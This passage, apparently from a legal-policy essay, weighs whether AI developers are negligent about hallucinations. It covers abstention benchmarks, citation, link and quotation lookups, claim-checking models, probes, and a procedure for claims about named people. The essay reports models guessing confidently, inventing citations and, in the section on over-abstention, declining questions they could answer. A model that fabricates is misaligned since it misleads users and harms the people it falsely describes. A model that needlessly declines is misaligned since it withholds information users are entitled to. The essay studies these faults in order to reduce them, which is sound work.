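Combining the two models worked better than using either alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, and the number of correct answers hardly changed. Unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more unnecessary lookups, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary lookup. It almost certainly is, since a court may sanction a lawyer for a wrong citation. The second model added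 about 1% to the cost.

But a model's confidence is not always a good guide. Demir cites research in which Jev remained confident when the question contained no relevant information. He also cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues covering 20 datasets, which showed that training models to reason step by step can make them worse at abstaining. This is a problem for any company that relies on more reasoning to reduce hallucinations. The effect appears avoidable in newer models, though, since the model with the lowest rate of wrong guesses in late 2026 achieved it at a high reasoning setting.

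### How often leading models guess

That result comes from AA-Omniscience, a test in which Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 open questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test to measure both what models can recall and whether they abstain when they do not know the answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers were false. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct, so models guess more often than it suggests.

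Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, which is about 4.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 48. Together, these figures imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions.

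| Model | Hallucination rate | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2.1 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 4.6 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17.3 | 13 |

The model with the lowest error rate isn't always the best choice. Carbon gave ten more right answers per 100 than Argon and 2.5 more wrong ones, so Argon is preferable only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost 9, Argon would score about 29, Carbon about 16 and Opus about −90.

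The 59% figure belongs to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second of all models for accuracy on this test, so it must have answered at least as many questions correctly as Opus and given no more than about 20 wrong answers per 100. A model that knew 98 of 100 answers and guessed wrongly at the other two would have a rate of 100%, yet it would give no more wrong answers than Argon.

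### Whether the gap proves that a better design was available

Some of the difference is a matter of taste. On an earlier version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 15% of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and gave wrong answers to 51% of the rest. Argon gave about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, and GPT-6 Astra gave about 19. With one point subtracted for each wrong answer, their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. With three points subtracted, Argon would have scored about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. Which design is better depends on the harm a wrong answer does, and a jury would have to decide that for the product at issue.

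Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when GPT-6 Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining 51% of the time, compared with 92% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Based on the 63% accuracy reported later that month, wrong answers fell from about 38 per 100 questions to 19. This is the best evidence that a developer can reduce guessing without losing right answers. It doesn't prove that abstention training caused the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra was also a more capable model, at 2.5 times the price per token, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

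OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not know about the problem. Its researchers explained in 2025 why models guess, and their summary cites the company's published rules for its models, under which admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. A plaintiff could use those rules as evidence of the standard the company had set itself, as Och warned about internal policies. GPT-6.2 Astra also has a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 50% on the current version of the test. The newer model may still state fewer falsehoods if its accuracy rose enough, but the company should have checked this before release and kept the results.

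A plaintiff would nevertheless struggle to win with the rankings alone. A competitor's score shows that a lower rate is possible but doesn't identify the training method, and the plaintiff in *Walters* lost partly because he could not name what OpenAI should have done differently. Artificial Analysis reported Argon's score on 30 September 2026, and at the end of October Google was still offering Argon and Carbon only to selected users. Georgia precedent requires an alternative design to be "a marketable reality", so neither model would help someone harmed in the spring of 2026. Cohere's Command A+ had a rate of 14%, which makes it harder to dismiss Google's results as peculiar to one company. A low rate alone doesn't prove that a model is useful, though, since a model that knew little and always abstained would score 0%.

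The answer also depends on the legal standard. The Hangzhou court compared a product with the market average, and a rate of 59% doesn't look unusual beside the 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could decide that most of the industry's models guess too much. The gap is good evidence that developers could have reduced guessing by late 2026, but much weaker evidence that a particular developer was careless.

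### What abstention takes from users

The AA-Omniscience figures give a rough estimate of how many correct answers users might lose to over-abstention, which is declining to answer a question the model would have answered correctly. A company that replaced Claude Opus 5.5 with Gemini 4 Carbon would lose about 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoid about 13 wrong ones. The change would be worthwhile if a wrong answer did at least 0.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. Some of the lost answers may be due to Opus knowing more, not to over-abstention by Gemini. Users of most products also ask easier questions than those on this test, so both numbers would be smaller in practice.

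Developers also worry that a chatbot that often declines to answer could lose users to one that guesses, even if the guesses are poor. The chatbots in NewsGuard's test stopped declining once more of them could search the web, and their makers presumably did not expect customers to complain. A court need not count all of this commercial pressure as a burden. Users who prefer the guessing chatbot because it gives them more correct information do lose something when it abstains, but if they prefer it because they can't tell when it is guessing, the company is benefiting from their mistake. A stranger whom the chatbot defames has no say in which chatbot users choose.

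In some work, a guess is useful even when it is probably wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the example of writing new software features. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has no comparable way to test the answer, so a guess would be dangerous.

A model can often avoid making a false statement without refusing to answer. It can ask what the user means or leave out a detail it is unsure of. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day. A company that complains about the drawbacks of answering "I don't know" should therefore have tried these milder options first.

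### Applying the five questions

The case is strongest against a developer that made no attempt to measure or reduce guessing. By late 2026 the cause of guessing had been public for more than a year, and competitors had shown that models can abstain much more often and remain useful. Measuring it takes little extra work, because a developer that already runs factual tests only has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. The cost of training is harder to judge. Demir's experiment took 90 minutes on one graphics card, so experiments on small models are affordable, but that is little help in estimating the cost of retraining a leading model and checking that nothing else got worse.

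None of the training methods is mature enough for a court to require it by name. Much of the published evidence comes from small models answering short questions, so it is unclear how well the methods work in long answers, where a model has to decide whether to include each of many facts. Three-way rewards also have a known and serious side effect: they can make a model abstain constantly. A developer that tried one, found that it made the model useless and kept a record of the results would have a good defence for leaving it out.

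A deployer usually cannot retrain another company's model, but it can choose which model to buy and how to use it. Telling a model to admit uncertainty takes almost no effort, so a company should probably do it, but it deserves little credit for this because the model may not follow the instruction. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays after Kalai and colleagues told it to answer only if it knew, and Demir cites legal research in which most models produced arguments even when told to stop if they had no factual basis.

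Better evidence supports using a second model to decide whether to release an answer, at least for questions with a fixed list of options. In Demir's study, pplx-decider cost 1.2 cents per 1,000 questions. TypeSafe released the first decision model in September 2026, so a company was not careless if it lacked one before then. More than 170 existed by October, and legal publishers will soon find it hard to explain why they haven't tested any.

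Abstention prevents harm only when the model has some signal that it lacks the answer. It would have prevented the accusation against Mark Walters, since ChatGPT had just correctly stated that it could not open the document. It does much less to stop a falsehood that appears often in the training text, because the model will have good reason to be confident in it. A familiar name can also make a model answer when it has no information about the person. Search results that are relevant but inadequate can lead even a fairly cautious model to guess, so a deployer needs to measure abstention in the finished product, with search switched on.

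The right threshold depends on the product. If a company chose a model to answer questions about drug doses by accuracy alone, it would be ignoring how many wrong doses the model states, which is the figure that matters most to patients. Choosing the same model for a trivia game would not be considered careless.

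## Checking claims, quotations and citations

Training a model to abstain does little about errors it is confident in, but checking the finished answer can still catch some of them. The cheapest checks look up something with a definite answer, such as whether a court decision exists. The most expensive checks use another model to search for evidence on every claim and judge the claim against it, and they make more mistakes. By late 2026, a company has little excuse for not looking up the cases, links and quotations its product gives. Checking every claim in every answer is still too expensive and unreliable to expect of an ordinary chatbot.

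### Newer models still invent citations

Demir warns against assuming that better models will make such checks unnecessary, because citation errors have not fallen steadily from one ChatGPT model to the next. The evidence comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight models, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

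If these errors occurred independently, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invented case would be 22% at the lowest rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. The count excludes real cases that don't support the point cited, so the full error rate is higher. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the experiment didn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra invents cases, but it does show that a company should measure this for each new model before dropping a safeguard.

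Professional users have their own duty to check, but many evidently don't check. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* which found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. Some of those references may come from deliberate fraud instead of AI.

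### Looking up cases, papers and links

A US case citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. The invented *Varghese* decision in *Mata*, for example, had the reference 925 F.3d 1339. A program can look up that page in a database and compare the name of the case there with the name in the draft. It has to compare names because a false citation may borrow a real reference. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

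A case may be real even if the program can't find it. Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5, which was more likely to look elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25%. A legal publisher with its own comprehensive database should be able to avoid most of these false alarms. A start-up may not be able to, since commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search, but it can at least tell the user that it could not find the case. A start-up has less excuse for false alarms in Canada, where a free database covers courts across the country.

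References to academic papers are harder to match because people write them in many different ways. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a free tool that looks up references in three scholarly databases and returns results within seconds. Badalova and Mayr tested it and four similar tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. The tool with the most false alarms flagged 53 of the 71 sound references.

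*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, also found that most suspicious references had mismatched records or ordinary citation mistakes, although 30 were hallucinated. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), however, concludes that matching titles against databases is enough to detect invented references. The results are compatible if a failed match is treated as a reason to check again, not as proof of invention. These checking tools often had to extract references from PDF files and made errors in doing so. An AI company can avoid those errors by having its model output the title, authors and year separately.

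Links are the easiest to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited. Between 3% and 13% did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The paper also introduced a free 83-line tool that requests each page and, if it is missing, checks the archive. When three models could use the tool to correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

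The tool could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because sites blocked automated visits or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so a company should not delete every link the tool cannot confirm. It also shouldn't leave the decision to a weak model, since GPT-5-nano called the tool and then kept producing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Ordinary software can hide those rejected addresses instead.

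These lookups easily pass the Hand formula. Suppose that looking up a legal citation costs 1 cent, an invented figure, and catches 80% of false citations. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the lookup would be worthwhile if a false citation did at least 19 cents of harm on average. A few minutes of a lawyer's time cost more than that, even before any sanctions.

### Quotations

In 2023, Volokh proposed checking whether each quotation appears in the model's training data. He wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that he had found quotations were wrong most of the time in many of his own tests. He thought the free speech argument for protecting AI companies from negligence claims was stronger when a claim went beyond a failure to check quotations or web addresses.

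*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) showed that software can search a model's training data in seconds for passages that match its answer word for word. The data in this case held 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents. The software sorts every position in the data in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, it checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle of the sorted list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. About 40 such steps are enough to search a trillion positions.

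OLMoTrace took 4.46 seconds on average to trace a 458-token answer on one rented machine with no graphics chips, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of disk space. At the system's published disk speeds, tracing a 50-token quotation would take about 0.6 seconds, or 0.3 cents of a user's time at the $18 an hour assumed earlier. The check was therefore feasible by April 2025 for a developer that held its own training data. A deployer using someone else's model usually has no access to that data.

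However, OLMoTrace was not built to verify quotations, and a match shows only that the words appear somewhere in the training data. They may come from a novel, or from a page that attributes them to the wrong person, so the check should also look for the supposed speaker's name near the words. It will also flag some genuine quotations, because they may be translated or shortened, or may come from a page published after training ended.

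Products with retrieval grounding can run a simpler check by comparing the quoted words with the passages the model received, allowing for brackets and omissions. The software already holds those few pages of text, so the comparison is almost instant. A deployer can do this without the developer's help, and it costs almost nothing.

Volokh reasoned that users would lose little under his fallback of dropping quotation marks, because the quotations were so unreliable. That argument is weaker now that many products quote from documents they have just fetched. A better rule would be to put quotation marks only around words the software has found in a source, and to paraphrase everything else. Even under this rule, a model could invent a doctor's confession, which would look less authentic without quotation marks but would still be an accusation against the doctor.

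### Whether the source supports the claim

A real case or a working link may still not support the sentence it follows. The tracker that Demir cites included 933 court matters in which someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared research reports by 14 models and found that factual accuracy was the weakest part of their citations. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, while more superficial measures of citation quality stayed stable, so a company that tests only whether its links work would miss the decline.

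A company can check whether a source supports a claim by giving both to a second model and asking it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. For each claim, the model received the full opinion and had to decide whether the opinion supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%.

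The models were much better at detecting claims that the opinion contradicted than claims it did not address. On average, they marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the unaddressed ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, passed 49% of the unaddressed claims, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best, passed 3.7%. The models wrongly flagged only about 2% of the claims that the opinion supported.

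One reason models misjudge claims is that they fill gaps in the source from memory. One opinion mentioned only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of a traffic law, while the claim being checked described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. Most of the models accepted the claim because they had learned what the section covers. Strictly, that was a mistake, though a lawyer would probably not mind it. Relying on memory is dangerous when the model remembers the general rule but the court decided something else.

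Checking is harder when the model has to find the source itself. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and let AI agents search for the cited cases. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, although a few others contained genuine mistakes by the original lawyers. Claude Opus 4.8, using Anthropic's Claude Code software, was right in 76% of the cases it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

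GPT-5 took 15 steps on average to check an excerpt, and half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. Some of its misses occurred because it ran out of steps or finished before it had looked at every citation. An ordinary program that works through the list is a safer way to check whether each case exists. The company can then use the model only for questions that require judgement.

A simpler safeguard is to require search products to open the pages they cite. These products often answer from the short snippets in a list of results. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), 6.4% of citations were unfaithful to their source when the model had read only snippets, against about 2% when it had opened a page. The questions may have differed in difficulty, so opening the page may not account for the whole gap, but the requirement is modest.

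Another option is to require a second model to agree with the first, as in Demir's pairing of Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider. He found that GLM 5.3 Flash with pplx-decider gave 12.8% wrong citations, against 18.4% for Gemini alone, and cost about a ninth as much. Reducing wrong citations further required far more human work. When he counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best arrangement for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

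### Checking claims one by one

Many answers have no citations or make claims that their citations don't cover. Checking these answers requires full claim verification. The best-known early version is SAFE, from 2024. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how a model breaks a long answer into individual facts, searches the web for each one, and judges whether the results support it. The system can then remove a doubtful claim, revise it or mark it for the reader.

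If an answer states that Dr John Marsh, a surgeon in Leeds, was convicted of fraud in 2019, the checker might split it into claims about his profession, his city, the conviction, the offence and the year. Each claim must make sense on its own, because a search for "he was convicted in 2019" is useless. Splitting can also hide an error. If the surgeon and the convicted man are different people called John Marsh, the checker may still find a web page that supports each claim.

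Even a good checker raises many false alarms, because most claims are true. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, one of them false, and a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average it will catch 0.8 false claims and wrongly flag 0.95 true ones (5% of 19), so more than half of its flags will be mistakes. Deleting every flagged claim is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least about 1.2 times as much harm as a true one does good.

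The problem grows as models improve. If only one claim in 200 is false, then for every 200 claims the same checker catches 0.8 false ones on average but wrongly flags about 10 true ones.

Published results allow the same calculation for real checkers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to check names, dates and similar details by searching the web, in order to label data for another experiment. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details. The other rows use Demir and Canbaz's results for claims that the opinion did not address.

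| Checker | False claims caught, out of 1 | True claims wrongly flagged, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, searching the web | 0.81 | 3.0 |
| Average of seven models, given the cited opinion | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the cited opinion | 0.96 | Under 0.1 |

The tests used different material, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, checkers appear to do much better when they already have the right document than when they must search for evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also suggests that the open-ended task is difficult. Its method averaged 71% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims. Guessing would score 50%.

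A company can reduce false alarms by checking flagged claims again. If a second checker had the same error rates as the one in the invented example and made its mistakes independently, the two would both flag the same 0.64 false claims and only 0.05 true ones on average. Real checkers' mistakes are not independent. In Demir and Canbaz's test, all seven models got the same eight claims wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were unrelated. But most of the errors were peculiar to one or two models, so a second check by a different model is still useful.

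Each claim needs its own search and judgement, so longer answers cost more to check. At the invented prices used earlier for retrieval, one search and 6,000 tokens of reading cost 1.1 cents per claim, or 22 cents for an answer with 20 claims. Catching a false claim would cost about 28 cents if every answer contained one, and $2.75 if only one answer in ten did. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches, and consider such systems too slow to run while the model is writing.

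FaStFact, one of the systems that *ElementCheck* describes, saves money by not searching for evidence on claims the model is already confident about, but this could also let through the confident errors that abstention misses. Another system, described in *SAFE* (2026) and unrelated to the 2024 system of the same name, checks each step of an answer against evidence and has the model repair a faulty step before continuing. It averaged over 84% accuracy on questions that required several facts, with fewer than 15 model calls, and was more efficient than having the model check itself without guidance. Likewise, the automatic recheck that Volokh suggests for a program's accusations is likely to work better if the program consults evidence than if it only asks the model whether it is sure.

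### Signals from the model itself

Some methods estimate whether a claim is false without consulting any source. One is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which researchers developed in 2023 and 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. The entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over all the meanings, where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, each had a share of one third, so the entropy was ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas three identical answers would have scored zero.

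A model that has learned a common myth will repeat it every time, so agreement between its answers doesn't prove that they are true. Sampling ten answers also costs roughly ten times as much as sampling one.

Obeso and colleagues tested a method that needs much less computation. As a model writes each token, it produces a long list of numbers representing its internal state. A *probe* multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to a made-up name, date or citation. The researchers trained their probes on about 25,000 answers, many of them labelled by Claude using web searches. Because the model computes its internal state anyway, the probe adds almost no computation or delay.

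On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71. The score is the chance that a method rates a random hallucinated detail as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct details, the probe caught 72% of hallucinated ones. In an answer with 20 details, one of them false, it would have a 72% chance of catching the false detail and would wrongly flag about two correct ones on average.

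Obeso and colleagues do not consider probe-based detection reliable enough for a commercial product. They had the system stop and decline to answer whenever the probe flagged a possible hallucination, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers. Probes are also meant to detect made-up details, so they can miss a false connection between real ones, such as a real conviction attributed to the wrong Dr Marsh.

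A probe may be more useful for choosing which claims to check by search. In the example, it would send 2.6 claims for checking instead of 20, and the cost would fall from 22 cents to about 3 cents. If the search caught 80% of the false claims it received, the combination would catch an average of 0.58 false claims per answer, compared with 0.8 for searching everything. That might be a sensible compromise for an ordinary chatbot, though nobody appears to have tested it at scale.

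The developer or a deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights can install a probe. A deployer that rents a closed model cannot see its internal state, but it could run the text through a second, open model that has a probe, at the added cost of running that model. Probes detected other models' hallucinations nearly as well as those of their own model.

### Which checks are a fair minimum

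Lookups do well on most of the five questions for judging a technique. They work on real output, cost little and catch a well-defined error. Free tools for checking references and links have existed since early 2026, and legal publishers have long owned the databases they need. The main side effect of lookups is false alarms, which do little damage if the product reports that it could not find a source instead of calling the source fake. A lookup takes a second or so and applies only to answers with a citation or link, so the objection from OpenAI's expert in *Walters*, that intervening in real time would undercut a chatbot's speed, is a poor reason to skip it.

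A fair minimum is to look up legal citations and links before showing them, and to compare quotations with the retrieved text. A developer whose model produces quotations without retrieving the source should check the words against the model's training data or print them without quotation marks. For academic references, a company should run the lookup but could reasonably show unmatched ones with a warning, since current tools reject many valid ones. A plaintiff would have more trouble blaming a small deployer for not searching a database it could not afford.

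Checking whether a source supports a claim is a fair minimum for companies that sell cited answers to lawyers or doctors. Their customers pay for the connection between claim and source, and the product already has the document. The company should choose a checker that is good at noticing missing support, because the best models are much better at this than the worst. For a general chatbot, it would be reasonable to check only the answers people are likely to act on and, for the rest, to have the system open the pages it cites.

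It is reasonable to require open-ended verification only where one false claim, such as a drug dose or an accusation of crime, could do serious harm. Even then, the system should have a flagged claim checked again or reviewed by a person before deleting it, because the flag may well be wrong. A company is not careless for leaving open-ended verification out of a travel planner, or for not using probes, which their own developers do not yet consider ready for use.

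## Extra caution about named people and organisations

A false accusation usually harms someone who had no part in the conversation. The journalist who received ChatGPT's embezzlement story about Mark Walters had accepted OpenAI's terms and could check what he read, but Walters had no such opportunity. Many people in his position never find out, because chatbot conversations are private and an employer who rejects an applicant over one seldom explains why. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, audited eight models and built a tool for people to test their own names, because users otherwise have little idea what a model associates with them. Businesses can be harmed too. Wolf River Electric alleges that it lost customers over a lawsuit that did not exist.

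Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday accepts some risk of error in return for a quick answer, but a stranger whom the chatbot falsely accuses of fraud gets nothing in return. This is a good reason for extra caution about named people and organisations, even in a product whose other answers nobody checks.

### Why a familiar name can be dangerous

Models tend to be accurate about very famous people and to guess about others. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) contrast ChatGPT's accurate account of the accusations against Richard Nixon with its false claim that Lemley was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and they suspect the model turned this association into an accusation.

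But a completely unfamiliar name can protect its owner, because the model may decline to answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that this is the default behaviour of its Claude models. They studied *features*, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer, and is active whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group, and the model then answers. Claude answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, whose name was unfamiliar. When the researchers activated the suppressing features for Batkin, Claude named a sport more or less at random.

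The model makes errors when it recognises a name but does not know the fact. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less prominent researcher. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, Claude also declined to answer about Karpathy.

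An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Strengthening the model's "unknown entity" signal made it refuse almost every question. Anthropic's explanation is incomplete. Its researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model. But if newer ones work similarly, the people most at risk may be those with a modest public profile, such as a local councillor or a radio host, because the model may recognise their names but have little other information about them.

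Asking a model whether it knows someone can help catch invented people, but it won't show whether the model has the facts about someone familiar. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, had three leading models choose which of two names they knew more about. When one name was invented and the model knew the other, the models chose the invented one once in 684 comparisons. But among names a model did know, its choices mostly followed general fame and were almost unrelated to how well it had described each one.

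### How often models get people wrong

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results from PersonQA, the company's own test of publicly available facts about people. The older o1 model answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly but hallucinated on 33%, and the smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. OpenAI attributed o3's results to its making more claims overall, both right and wrong. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. That would be an improvement only if a right answer about someone did at least 1.4 times as much good as a wrong one did harm.

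These results are now out of date. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* notes that the models could not browse the web during the test, so the figures are weak evidence about products with search. Outsiders also could not repeat the test. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, could find no further details of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. The sets cover fact-heavy conversations, answers that users had flagged as wrong, and medical, legal and financial questions. None of them is specifically about people, so the results do not show whether false accusations fell by as much.

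Li and Shi provide the most useful current figures. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people, companies, software tools and other subjects, giving each subject's role or field. The models had to answer from memory, and were told to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. When the models did not decline, 34% of their answers (43,831 of 128,349) contained no specific fact that the AI grader could confirm. Some of those answers were vague rather than false, and an answer passed if it contained one correct fact, even if the rest was invented, so the share of answers containing falsehoods could be lower or higher than 34%.

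Almost every model recognised Nobel laureates, while an average of 40% recognised a working researcher and 12% a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some models always wrote a confident biography and never declined. The worst cases included entirely made-up lives of little-known researchers with common names. Among computer science academics, average recognition was 64% for those in the United States, 33% in China and 26% in India, so a safeguard that relied on the model's own knowledge would probably protect some people better than others.

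### A graded procedure

A company can apply extra caution about named people and organisations in steps, running expensive checks only on sentences that could do serious harm. The software should check the draft answer as well as the question, because a harmless request can produce an accusation, as in *Walters*, where the journalist had only asked for a summary.

1. Find each statement about an identifiable person or organisation, including one that uses a description such as "the head teacher of the village school" instead of a name.
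2. Decide whether the statement makes a damaging factual claim, such as a crime, professional misconduct, illness or insolvency. If it does not, show it as usual.
3. If it does, look for a reliable source that makes the same claim and clearly concerns the same subject. A sensible starting rule is to require at least two matching details besides the name, such as an employer and a city, and no conflicting ones.
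4. If the search finds no such source, leave out the claim and tell the user that there was no reliable information on the point.

Each step can fail. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests names that could also refer to things other than people, and finds that models miss human names when the context is ambiguous. Adomite, for instance, is a real surname that could pass for a mineral. The second step has to catch implied accusations as well as explicit ones. A sentence reporting that an accountant resigned the day before police searched her office does not call her a criminal, but most readers will infer that she is one.

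The procedure misses a false accusation if any one step fails. Suppose the software finds 95% of the names and 90% of the damaging claims about them, and the source check then stops 90% of the false ones. If these errors are independent, the whole procedure stops about 77% of false accusations (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The procedure can still be worth using. In the earlier invented figures, one answer in 100,000 contains a falsehood that does $500 of harm, and a search costs 2.1 cents, including the user's time. The procedure prevents about 0.38 cents of harm per answer. If 2% of answers need a search, and a small model can screen every answer for 0.005 cents, the direct cost averages about 0.05 cents per answer. If the procedure also withholds a true statement worth $2 from one answer in 1,000, that adds 0.2 cents. The total burden is about 0.25 cents, which is less than the harm prevented, so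 the procedure passes. Most of that burden comes from withholding true statements, so a company should measure those losses before its computing costs.

### Three cases

In the first example, a user asks about the legal troubles of a prime minister who is on trial for bribery. The draft answer mentions the trial and an earlier conviction for tax evasion. The search finds hundreds of reports about the trial that identify him by his office, but nothing about tax evasion. The system keeps the claim about the trial and removes the one about the conviction. It should also check the wording, since reports of a trial do not support saying that he is guilty. It should search even when the person is famous, because a familiar name can make the model less likely to decline to answer.

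The second case involves a private person. A landlord asks why Anna Keller, who wants to rent a flat, was dismissed from her last job. The question assumes that she was dismissed. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found that even leading models failed to abstain when asked about things that do not exist, especially if the question presumed that they did. It tested invented terms and entities, so it is only indirect evidence about invented events. In Keller's case, the search finds a page listing her as a former employee and nothing about why she left. The system should reply that it found no reliable information about a dismissal. Saying that it cannot discuss the allegations against her would be worse than not replying, because it implies that there are some. The system should use the same neutral wording whether or not its draft contained an accusation.

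The third case involves the two doctors called John Marsh. A patient asks about the surgeon in Leeds, and the search returns a genuine news story about the fraud conviction of Dr John Marsh, a dentist in Bristol. The name and title match, but the profession and city conflict, so the system should leave the conviction out. It should also do so if the story gives only the name and title, because then nothing shows which doctor the story is about.

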